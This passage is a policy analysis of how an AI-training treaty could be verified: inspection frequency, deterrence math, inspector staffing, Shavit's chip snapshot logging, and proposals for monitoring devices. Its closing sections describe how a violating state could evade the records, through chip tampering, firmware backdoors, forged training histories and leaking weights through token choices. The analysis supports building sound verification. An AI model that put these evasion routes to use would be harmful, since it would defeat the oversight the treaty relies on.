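In this model, nothing can undo a violation once it has begun, so the inspector gains nothing by hiding the schedule from the violator. Random timing therefore matters for AI training mainly because operators can delete the evidence. If they could not, a few visits on published dates would be enough.

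### How much risk is enough to deter

A 90% chance of detection sounds convincing and a 50% chance doesn't, but which one deters a state depends on what it stands to win and lose. Suppose that a finished run is worth G to the violator, that getting caught costs L, and that a run caught in progress brings no gain. Cheating at a detection chance of P is worth (1 − P) × G − P × L, which is negative when:

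P > G ÷ (G + L)

Avenhaus and Krieger derive the same condition from a game with two periods and one inspection. If the inspection makes no errors, the inspector does best to pick either period with equal probability, and the inspected party complies if its loss from being caught would exceed its gain from an undetected violation.

| Gain compared with loss | Detection chance needed | Visits a year for a 30-day window |
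|---|---|---|
| a third as large | 25% | 4 |
| equal | 50% | 8 |
| 3 times as large | 75% | 17 |
| 9 times as large | 90% | 28 |
| 99 times as large | 99% | 56 |

Nobody knows these gains and losses for a prohibited AI model. A government that expects a modest commercial benefit might be deterred by a 25% risk of detection, while one that expects a lasting military lead might accept a 90% risk. Similarly, Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on the lessons of arms control for AI, that a leading state that expected its advantage to be decisive would have little reason to agree to monitoring at all.

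A higher penalty can replace some of the visits. If the gain from cheating is nine times the loss from being caught, tripling the loss lowers the necessary detection chance from 90% to 75% and the number of visits from 28 to 17. But the violator has to believe the penalty will be imposed. Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and on its consequences, such as more inspections or the loss of access to the other side's market.

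The calculation also assumes that states know the odds of being caught and weigh them calmly. A state may overestimate its skill at hiding or underestimate the inspectors, and its leaders may care more about the humiliation of being caught than about the model. Choosing between 50% and 90% would therefore be a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept. Daley sees the 1963 dispute over test-ban inspections the same way.

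### Finding a run in time to stop it

Wasil and colleagues want verification to give "early" warning, by which they mean detection before a state has gained a meaningful advantage. For a training run, that is before the run ends. A visit during the cleanup would be too late, as would one in the last days of the run if the treaty body needs time to decide what to do.

The next table allows one day of notice and seven days to reach a decision and stop the chips. The middle column gives the visits needed for a 90% chance of stopping the run, and the last column gives the visits needed for a 90% chance of finding it at all if cleanup takes seven days.

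| Run duration | Visits a year to stop the run | Visits a year to find it during the run or cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| 116 days | 8 | 7 |
| 54 days | 18 | 14 |
| 23 days | 55 | 29 |
| 9 days | 840 | 56 |
| 2.3 days | impossible | 101 |

The decision time makes little difference to the number of visits needed to stop a four-month run, but raises it by almost half for a 23-day run. The shortest realistic time for a run of 10^26 FLOP is about nine days, and stopping one that short would take more than two visits a day, which no inspectorate would make. If the treaty let inspectors shut a site down on the spot, stopping the 23-day run would take 38 visits a year and stopping the 9-day run would take 105.

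Finding a finished run is much easier if some evidence survives. If a trace lasted for a year, two or three visits a year would have a 90% chance of detecting the run, however short it was. Daley calls detection at that stage "information, not a warning", because the violator has already trained the model and copied it. Other states can still use the information to impose penalties, demand that the violator destroy the model, or speed up their own programs.

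Late detection also deters less. A violator caught during a run loses the model as well as paying the penalty, while a violator caught afterward may keep the model. In that case cheating is worth G − P × L, and a rational state complies only if:

P > G ÷ L

If the gain from finishing the run equals the loss from being caught, a 50% chance of catching it in progress is enough to deter it. Inspectors who always come afterward would have to be certain of finding it, and if the gain is larger than the loss, even certainty would not be enough. For later inspections to deter as well, the treaty would need heavier penalties for a completed run or a way to take the model away, which is hard with a file that fits on a few disks.

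### How many inspectors it would take

Suppose that a visit takes four inspectors three days, two on site and one for travel and reporting, or 12 inspector-days in total, and that each inspector works 200 days a year. A visit could easily take twice as many inspector-days if inspectors had to check thousands of chips. The table applies these assumptions to the 99 large data centers that Epoch AI tracks.

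| Visits a year at each site | Window caught with a 90% chance | Visits a year in total | Inspector-days | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 116 days | 693 | 8,300 | 42 |
| 16 | 54 days | 1,584 | 19,000 | 95 |
| 28 | 30 days | 2,772 | 33,000 | 170 |
| 120 | 7 days | 11,880 | 143,000 | 710 |
| 365 | 2.3 days | 36,135 | 434,000 | 2,200 |

Sixteen visits a year would take about as many inspectors as the chemical weapons inspectorate has, roughly 100. At 28 visits a year, the total number of visits would be close to the 3,000 or so verification activities that the IAEA carries out each year at more than 1,300 facilities. The salaries would be small next to the cost of the chips. At the $80,000 to $130,000 that international inspectors earn, 170 people would cost $14 million to $22 million a year, while idling the reference site for one week costs about $15 million.

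Stationing two inspectors permanently at a site would take fewer people than visiting it more than about 33 times a year. Surprise visits therefore require fewer people only for windows longer than about 25 days. Neither two resident inspectors nor a team that came every third day could watch a site day and night.

A treaty body could visit small sites less often than large ones. At a site a tenth the size of the reference site, a run of 10^26 FLOP with a 7-day cleanup would be exposed for 238 days, so four visits a year would be enough. A site as large as Colossus 2, where the same run might take nine days, would need 53. Small sites outnumber large ones, so the total number of visits for that run size would be lower than the table suggests. A lower threshold would raise the total by bringing in more sites and shortening the runs at all of them.

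False alarms add to the workload. If inspectors wrongly reported a violation in 1% of visits, 28 visits a year to each of 99 sites would produce about 28 false accusations a year. Avenhaus and Krieger treat each false alarm as harmful to both the inspector and the operator, and between rival governments one could cause a diplomatic crisis.

### What owners and governments would object to

At 28 two-day visits a year, inspectors would be on site for 56 days, or 15% of the time. At 120 visits, they would be there two days out of three. They could count chips and read records while the chips kept running, but opening or testing machines would interrupt customers' work.

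*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* estimates that the direct costs of inspecting data centers, including interruptions, would be lower than or roughly similar to the costs states accepted in nuclear inspections. That estimate assumes trustworthy monitoring devices are already built into the chips, so inspectors only have to check that the devices are present and intact. Without such devices, surprise visits would have to be much more frequent and more thorough.

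Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than cost. To tell whether a run is below the threshold, inspectors might look at chip inventories, network traffic, usage records and the training job itself. Daley lists what else they could learn, including how quickly a state can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work, and how a company organizes its most valuable process. He draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one side can reveal the other's weaknesses. The problem is worst at sites that mix permitted and forbidden activities. Unlike a missile silo, which has one purpose, a data center may run a shopping website, a military program and a prohibited run in the same building.

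Governments have accepted similar intrusions before. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* notes that nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Those two countries had decided that the danger justified the intrusion. Wasil and colleagues expect that a government's willingness to accept intrusion will depend on how much it distrusts its rivals and how much it fears advanced AI. Distrust makes a state want to inspect others but reluctant to let them in.

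Better technology may not resolve the conflict. Daley expects that software that can spot a forbidden run in a site's data would also extract more secrets from it, including from data that inspectors collected years earlier. A state that fears this will hand over less, which leaves its rivals less certain and makes them ask for more. He proposes that inspected states should be able to check for themselves what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, a property he calls filterability. He admits it is conjecture whether anyone could guarantee filterability against a hostile government.

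Surprise inspections make the dispute harder to settle because owners would use the notice time to protect their secrets. An operator who moves a confidential model off the machines before inspectors enter may be protecting customers or hiding a violation, and the inspectors would see the same empty disks either way. Operators of an enrichment plant can cover a centrifuge and leave the pipes in view, but at a data center the secrets and the evidence are often the same files. The operator and the inspectors would have to agree beforehand on which records must stay in place, and how much inspectors could find on two hours' notice would depend on that list.

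## Records that survive between visits

A list of files that must stay in place helps inspectors only if the operator cannot edit those files. If some record of the run is beyond the operator's control, cleaning up no longer ends the exposure window:

exposure window = run duration + cleanup time or life of the record, whichever is longer

If records of training last a year, inspectors who visit once a year can find traces of every run, even if everyone knows the date in advance. Finishing a run quickly doesn't hide it, and splitting it across several gaps between visits leaves records of each part. Nuclear inspectors already have such a record because uranium particles stay behind. Data centers have no known equivalent, so someone would have to build record-keeping into their chips or cables.

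### Chips that log their own training

Much of the later work draws on a design Shavit published in 2023. While a chip trains a model, its memory holds part of the model's parameters, which change with every update. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (the built-in software that controls it) interrupts the chip at random moments, copies those parameters to the owner's storage, and computes a hash of the copy. A hash is a short string of digits calculated from a file. Even a slight change to the file produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash.

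The owner keeps the copy of the parameters, and the chip keeps the copy's hash in memory that only the firmware can write to. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash, sends it to a server that the inspectors trust, and waits for a receipt before it resumes work. The copies have to be made at random moments because an operator who knew the timing could load harmless parameters just beforehand.

When inspectors later read the hashes from a chip, the owner has to explain each one by producing the matching copy and a training transcript. The transcript contains the run's settings, its random seed, the training data in the order used, and checkpoints saved along the way. The inspectors pick a few pairs of neighboring checkpoints, repeat the training from the first to the second, and check whether the result is close to the saved one. They have to allow small differences because hardware noise makes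 even identical runs drift apart. If the transcript passes, they can calculate from it how many FLOP the run used.

The owner can keep its data and model private. It first hands over only hashes of the transcript. The repeat training then runs on a small cluster that both sides trust. The cluster has no permanent storage or outside connection, and it outputs only whether the transcript passed.

Inspectors can only check chips they know exist, so Shavit adds a register that tracks each chip from the factory to its owner. They choose chips from the register at random, check their serial numbers against it, read their logs and look for signs of tampering. Splitting a run among several declared sites doesn't make it harder to expose, because inspectors can trace a snapshot from one chip to the transcript of the whole run.

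### How many chips inspectors would have to check

A single snapshot can expose a run, but only if the chip saved it after the run passed the threshold. Earlier snapshots prove nothing, because the operator could have stopped in time. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the threshold. His formula uses these quantities:

- H: the threshold, and so also the FLOP in the part of the run that counts as evidence
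- a: the FLOP that one chip can perform in a day
- T: the duration of that part in days
- C: the number of chips the owner has
- f: the average number of snapshots a chip saves per day
- Tm: the monitoring period, in days, after which inspectors check a new sample
- s: the number of chips they check in each period
- p: the chance of detection they want

The run occupies H ÷ (a × T) chips, and dividing by C gives the share of the owner's chips involved. The chance that one of them saved at least one snapshot during a monitoring period is 1 − e^(−f × Tm). Multiplying the two gives x, the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence:

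x = [H ÷ (a × T × C)] × (1 − e^(−f × Tm))

Inspectors check s chips in each of T ÷ Tm periods, so the chance that every check misses is (1 − x)^(s × T ÷ Tm). Setting this equal to 1 − p and solving for s gives Shavit's result:

s = [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − x)] × (Tm ÷ T)

One of Shavit's examples is a training run of 1.27×10^26 FLOP by an owner of 100,000 H100s. Each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, and the inspectors want a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days. At full speed, the run needs about 49,000 chips, or 49% of the total, for 30 days. Each of these has a 95% chance of holding a snapshot from the run, so x, the share of the owner's chips that hold one, is 0.47. According to Shavit's table, inspectors would have to check 60 chips a year.

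With a 30-day monitoring period, the printed formula gives only about 45. Replacing log(1 − x) with −x reproduces the 60, but that approximation is accurate only for small x. Either way, inspectors would check fewer than one chip in a thousand.

The number of checks rises as runs get smaller. For a run the size of GPT-3's (3.1×10^23 FLOP) and the same 100,000 chips, the table gives 24,300 checks a year.

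Training on fewer chips for longer barely helps a violator avoid detection. Shavit varied the duration up to a hundredfold, with runs that began on up to a fifth of the owner's chips, and found that the chance of detection never fell by as much as 5%. In the case that favors the violator most, the chance of detection drops from 90% to about 87%, but training takes a hundred times as long. He also proved that using more chips for less time cannot help, because the run uses the same total chip time and so leaves the same expected number of snapshots, spread over more chips.

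Several owners could each lend a few chips to a shared run, especially if their government ordered them to. To catch such runs, Shavit proposes sampling the world's chips as if they had one owner. He assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would need to check about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of finding any run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. If each inspector checks 1,000 a year, that takes 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

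By Epoch AI's count, the world had about half as much computing power in late 2025 as Shavit assumed, which halves his estimate of the number of inspectors needed. However, the MIRI draft's ban begins at 10^24 FLOP, and catching runs that small would multiply the halved estimate by ten, to about 1,200 inspectors.

### One visit a year

The table assumes that the reference site's chips save snapshots at Shavit's rate and keep the hashes for a year, and that inspectors visit once a year. It uses Shavit's formula to show how many chips inspectors must check for a 90% chance of finding the run, first if the operator used all 100,000 chips at once and then if it spread the same work over the whole year on as few chips as possible.

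| FLOP above the threshold | All chips at once | Spread over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 100 chips | 3,600 chips |
| 10^25 | 10 chips | 360 chips |
| 10^26 | 1 chip | 35 chips |

A violator who uses more chips to finish sooner also makes the site save snapshots more often. If 100,000 chips each save a snapshot every ten days, the site saves one about every nine seconds, so even a 5.6-hour run leaves about 2,300. Inspectors cannot know which method an operator chose, so they would have to plan for the figures in the right-hand column.

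More frequent visits would not reduce the work. With monthly visits, inspectors at the reference site would check about 3,800 chips a year to catch the smallest run in the table, compared with 3,600 in one annual visit. For a site without records, by contrast, the random-visit formula gave 28 surprise visits a year for a 90% chance of catching a 10^26 FLOP run. Those visits would take 336 inspector-days under the earlier staffing assumptions. Checking 35 chips takes about seven inspector-days at Shavit's pace of 1,000 chips per inspector per year, with the same 200 working days.

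Inspectors might not have to travel. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests asking owners to send in randomly chosen chips by serial number within 24 to 48 hours. The method is meant to show that chips have not left the country, but the same shipment could deliver the logs. The paper cites a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing center, where about 0.45% were replaced each year because of faults. At that rate, sending in 35 chips would add little to the reference site's normal repairs, while sending in 3,600 would mean removing eight times as many chips as normally fail in a year.

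Snapshots burden the owner mainly by interrupting work, because a synchronized run has to wait whenever one of its chips freezes for a snapshot. If each freeze lasted a second and stopped the whole site, the site would lose about a tenth of its time. A record that lasts a year allows less frequent snapshots. Taking one per chip every hundred days would cut the loss to about 1%, though inspectors would have to check 3,700 chips instead of 3,600.

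With annual visits, a violator could use a forbidden model for most of a year before anyone found out. If the rest of the field had stopped improving, the model would stay ahead throughout that time. Once the record is reliable, the inspection interval therefore depends on how soon other states need to know about a violation. Shavit suggests that inspectors who want to catch a run before it crosses the threshold, H, could aim to detect runs at a fraction of H and check chips continuously. If chips sent their hashes to a server as they created them, inspectors could demand an explanation while the run was still going.

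### What later proposals ask for

Proposals since 2023 differ in how often someone checks a site and what evidence builds up between checks. Wasil and colleagues use the New START treaty as one model, while *Article VII* from If Anyone Builds It would have the treaty agency verify chip use continuously. Baker and colleagues would combine six kinds of check, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues would monitor from outside and send inspectors when something looks wrong. American export rules already require reports from some data centers, as Avellar and Grunewald discuss.

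| Proposal | How often someone checks | Evidence that builds up between checks |
|---|---|---|
| New START model, Wasil and colleagues | up to 18 visits a year in total | activity logs, if the chips have them |
| Continuous verification, If Anyone Builds It | all the time | camera images; power, heat and network measurements; declared workloads |
| Six layers, Baker and colleagues | all the time, once the devices exist | chip logs, network traffic, power use |
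| Outside monitoring, Andersson Sundén and colleagues | all the time from outside; visits after anomalies | power-grid data, chip exports, cloud usage, voluntary reports |
| Export rules, Avellar and Grunewald | two reports a year | lists of chips |

Eighteen visits a year suited a missile treaty, but spread over the 99 large data centers that Epoch AI tracks, they would reach each site only about once every five and a half years. Even if all 18 went to one site at random times, they would have at least a 90% chance of catching a prohibited run only if the run and its cleanup together lasted 47 days or more. The reference site's run takes 23 days, so cleanup would have to take more than three weeks. Wasil and colleagues call the treaty's small number of structured inspections a "suggestive precedent" for data centers, but they also want inspectors to read activity logs on the chips. Those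 logs would have to survive for more than five years to cover the gap between visits.

Article VII leaves no gap in which to hide even a short run, because states would accept continuous verification of all chip use at declared sites. The agency's technical staff would choose the methods. The listed options include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and mechanisms on the chips themselves, some of them added to existing hardware. Operators would also declare their workloads, and the agency could rerun some of them at its own facility to check the declarations.

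The agency could also change how the chips work to make training easier to tell from permitted use. It could limit the speed of connections between chips, FLOP per second, memory speed, or numerical precision. Limits on connections would have to be very strict. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one proposal to hold each chip to less than 1 gigabyte (8 gigabits) per second when communicating outside an approved group of chips. Google trained its 12-billion-parameter model across four regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

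Continuous verification is only as reliable as its methods. If nobody can verify a chip's work, the draft's fallback is to switch the chip off, which is much easier to check than what a running chip is computing.

Baker and colleagues analyze only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Three thousand H100s at 50% utilization perform about 10^25 FLOP in three months, ten times the MIRI draft's limit. Their scheme would therefore cover frontier runs, but it was not designed for runs just above that limit. Three of its six layers are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues expect that each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance alone, so a violator would have to defeat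 all six.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a network for monitoring AI, modeled on the organization preparing to monitor the nuclear test ban, which runs 337 monitoring facilities. The network would collect data all year, so a short training run would not fall between two readings. But a switch from serving customers to training may barely change a site's power use, and export data show where chips went but not what they do. Companies' voluntary reports would give the most direct information about the chips' work, but a violator would withhold or falsify them. Without a record at the site, inspectors following up an alarm would also have to arrive before the cleanup ended.

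Under the export rules, data centers with a special American authorization to receive controlled chips must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. A 116-day run fits between two reports with two months to spare, but more frequent reports would not solve the problem, because the owner writes the inventory and it looks the same whether or not the chips trained a forbidden model. Even a half-yearly report could reveal a run of a few hours if it included a trustworthy account of what the chips did. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest auditing how much computing capacity cloud companies provide to customers, which would come closer to measuring use. They rate the effectiveness of these audits as medium.

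### How ready the recording devices are

As of 2026, no one has shown that any of the recorders these proposals depend on would work against a determined state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates both chip-level FLOP meters and proofs of training like Shavit's as technically plausible but still in need of research and development. H100s already have operation counters, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and an operator can access them through the firmware.

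The review cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. If the work began at the end of 2026, wide coverage would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Software classifiers that use measurements such as power, network traffic and chip activity have identified AI training with 95% accuracy. But the users in those tests were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on training disguised as other work.

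#### Recording traffic at the edge of the site

Devices outside the chips could be in use sooner, because inspectors could attach them to existing data centers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed design, a device that would sit on every cable between a data center and the outside world and compute hashes of whatever passed through. The inspectors would keep the hashes, while the data itself would stay with the owner.

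Later, the inspectors would choose hashes at random. The owner would send the matching data to a secure facility, which would repeat the work to confirm that the chips had produced those answers. If the declared work accounts for all the chips' time, none is left for a hidden run. Checking 3,200 hashes gives a 96% chance of catching an owner who has falsified one record in a thousand.

Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. Passive splitters in the optical cables give each side its own copy of the signal, so the owner can confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors, and both sides can check the device's processors. Each side supplies part of any random numbers the device needs.

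Keeping a year-long record would be affordable. For 100,000 chips answering customers at full speed, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year's record would take 200 petabytes of hashes for the inspectors and 1,260 petabytes of data for the owner. The owner's hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a site. These estimates are deliberately high, and grouping data before hashing could reduce them by several orders of magnitude.

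The device's main weakness is that an operator could send out a finished model hidden in ordinary answers. A language model usually has several acceptable next words, and the choice among them can carry a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this channel would carry about 0.1 bits per token even if inspectors reran the computation to check it. A site with 200,000 chips, all generating answers at full speed, could leak 40 megabits per second. At half that rate, the reference site would need six days to send out a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, compared with three hours or less over an ordinary link.

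Six days is a short delay for a state that has just finished a prohibited run. The violator could also keep the model on site and use it there, sending out only short results. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their device cannot prevent this, and they want other devices to monitor traffic between the chips. They also note that AI software is becoming easier to reproduce exactly, which would leave less room for hidden messages.

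The design is still conceptual. Its components exist, and stock exchanges already use similar equipment to timestamp trades, but Cankaya and colleagues have only simulated part of it, at 39 megabits per second. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Even a working device would need guards or sensors around the building to make sure no other connection led out.

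Baker and colleagues reach a similar judgment about the technical layers in general. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect that violators could get around the devices until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and colleagues allow for such a delay. In their proposal, inspectors would begin with ongoing physical access to the chips, and better on-chip mechanisms would later permit fewer inspections and more use of the chips.

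### Ways around the records

#### Tampering

Shavit accepts that a chip's owner, who has unlimited time alone with it, can defeat its security features. His scheme relies on the damage being visible afterward. A violator would have to alter every chip in the run, and inspectors would need to find only one of them.

Inspectors would also have to check that the chips were real. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme involved non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment runs and cryptographically verify the identity of a sample of chips.

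A state that controls a chipmaker could have the company build a secret way to switch off logging into its officially signed firmware, and the chip would show no damage. Shavit suggests open hardware designs that rivals can examine, but he does not solve the wider problem of sabotaged supply chains.

#### False histories

An owner could also leave the logs alone and lie about what they mean. Researchers have published attacks on earlier methods of proving how someone trained a model. Shavit's version has to withstand a stronger opponent, who knows the true training history and may be willing to use more computing on a forgery than on the run. Nobody has found a method that is both efficient and provably secure against such an opponent.

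The inspectors have some advantages. The owner must commit to a transcript before knowing how the inspectors will test it, and they can keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does. They could also require the owner to register the data and settings before training begins, when nobody knows which parameters the snapshots will capture. It is unclear how registration would work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its own training data during the run.

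A developer could also hide one long run by reporting it as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit would counter this by requiring every run to start from random parameters that inspectors can check. But fine-tuning would need an exception because it starts from a finished model, and the agency would then have to add up the FLOP of every run in the chain.

#### Secrecy

Hashes reveal much less than the open records that inspectors would want to read on surprise visits, but an inspector could still recover a short answer by hashing guesses until one matches the recorded hash. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a single specialized chip could recover answers of fewer than seven tokens in a month, so they recommend hashing at least ten tokens together.

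Governments may still object to the more intrusive methods. According to the notes to Article VII, parties will want to protect military secrets and user data, and the article lets the agency treat sites differently according to their importance for national security. A military data center is a likely place for a forbidden run, so lighter checks there would weaken the whole system.

#### Chips without a recorder

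Shavit's method cannot yet tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling, so he expects some chips would have to be exempt from monitoring. Even a small exemption matters at a low threshold. If 1% of the reference site's chips were exempt, those 1,000 chips would finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in 23 days, although a run of 10^26 FLOP would take them more than six years. Chips at undeclared sites would not be sampled unless the register included them.

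Most of the world's existing chips pose the same problem because they lack this kind of firmware. Shavit suggests that owners might permanently attach a secure processor to some older chips, and Baker and colleagues favor external devices for the same reason. Shavit expected older chips to matter less as faster ones replaced them, but if a treaty halted progress in chips, the existing ones would remain among the best available. Until someone fits them with recorders that inspectors trust, the agency would have to station people beside them, switch them off, or accept that some runs could leave no record.
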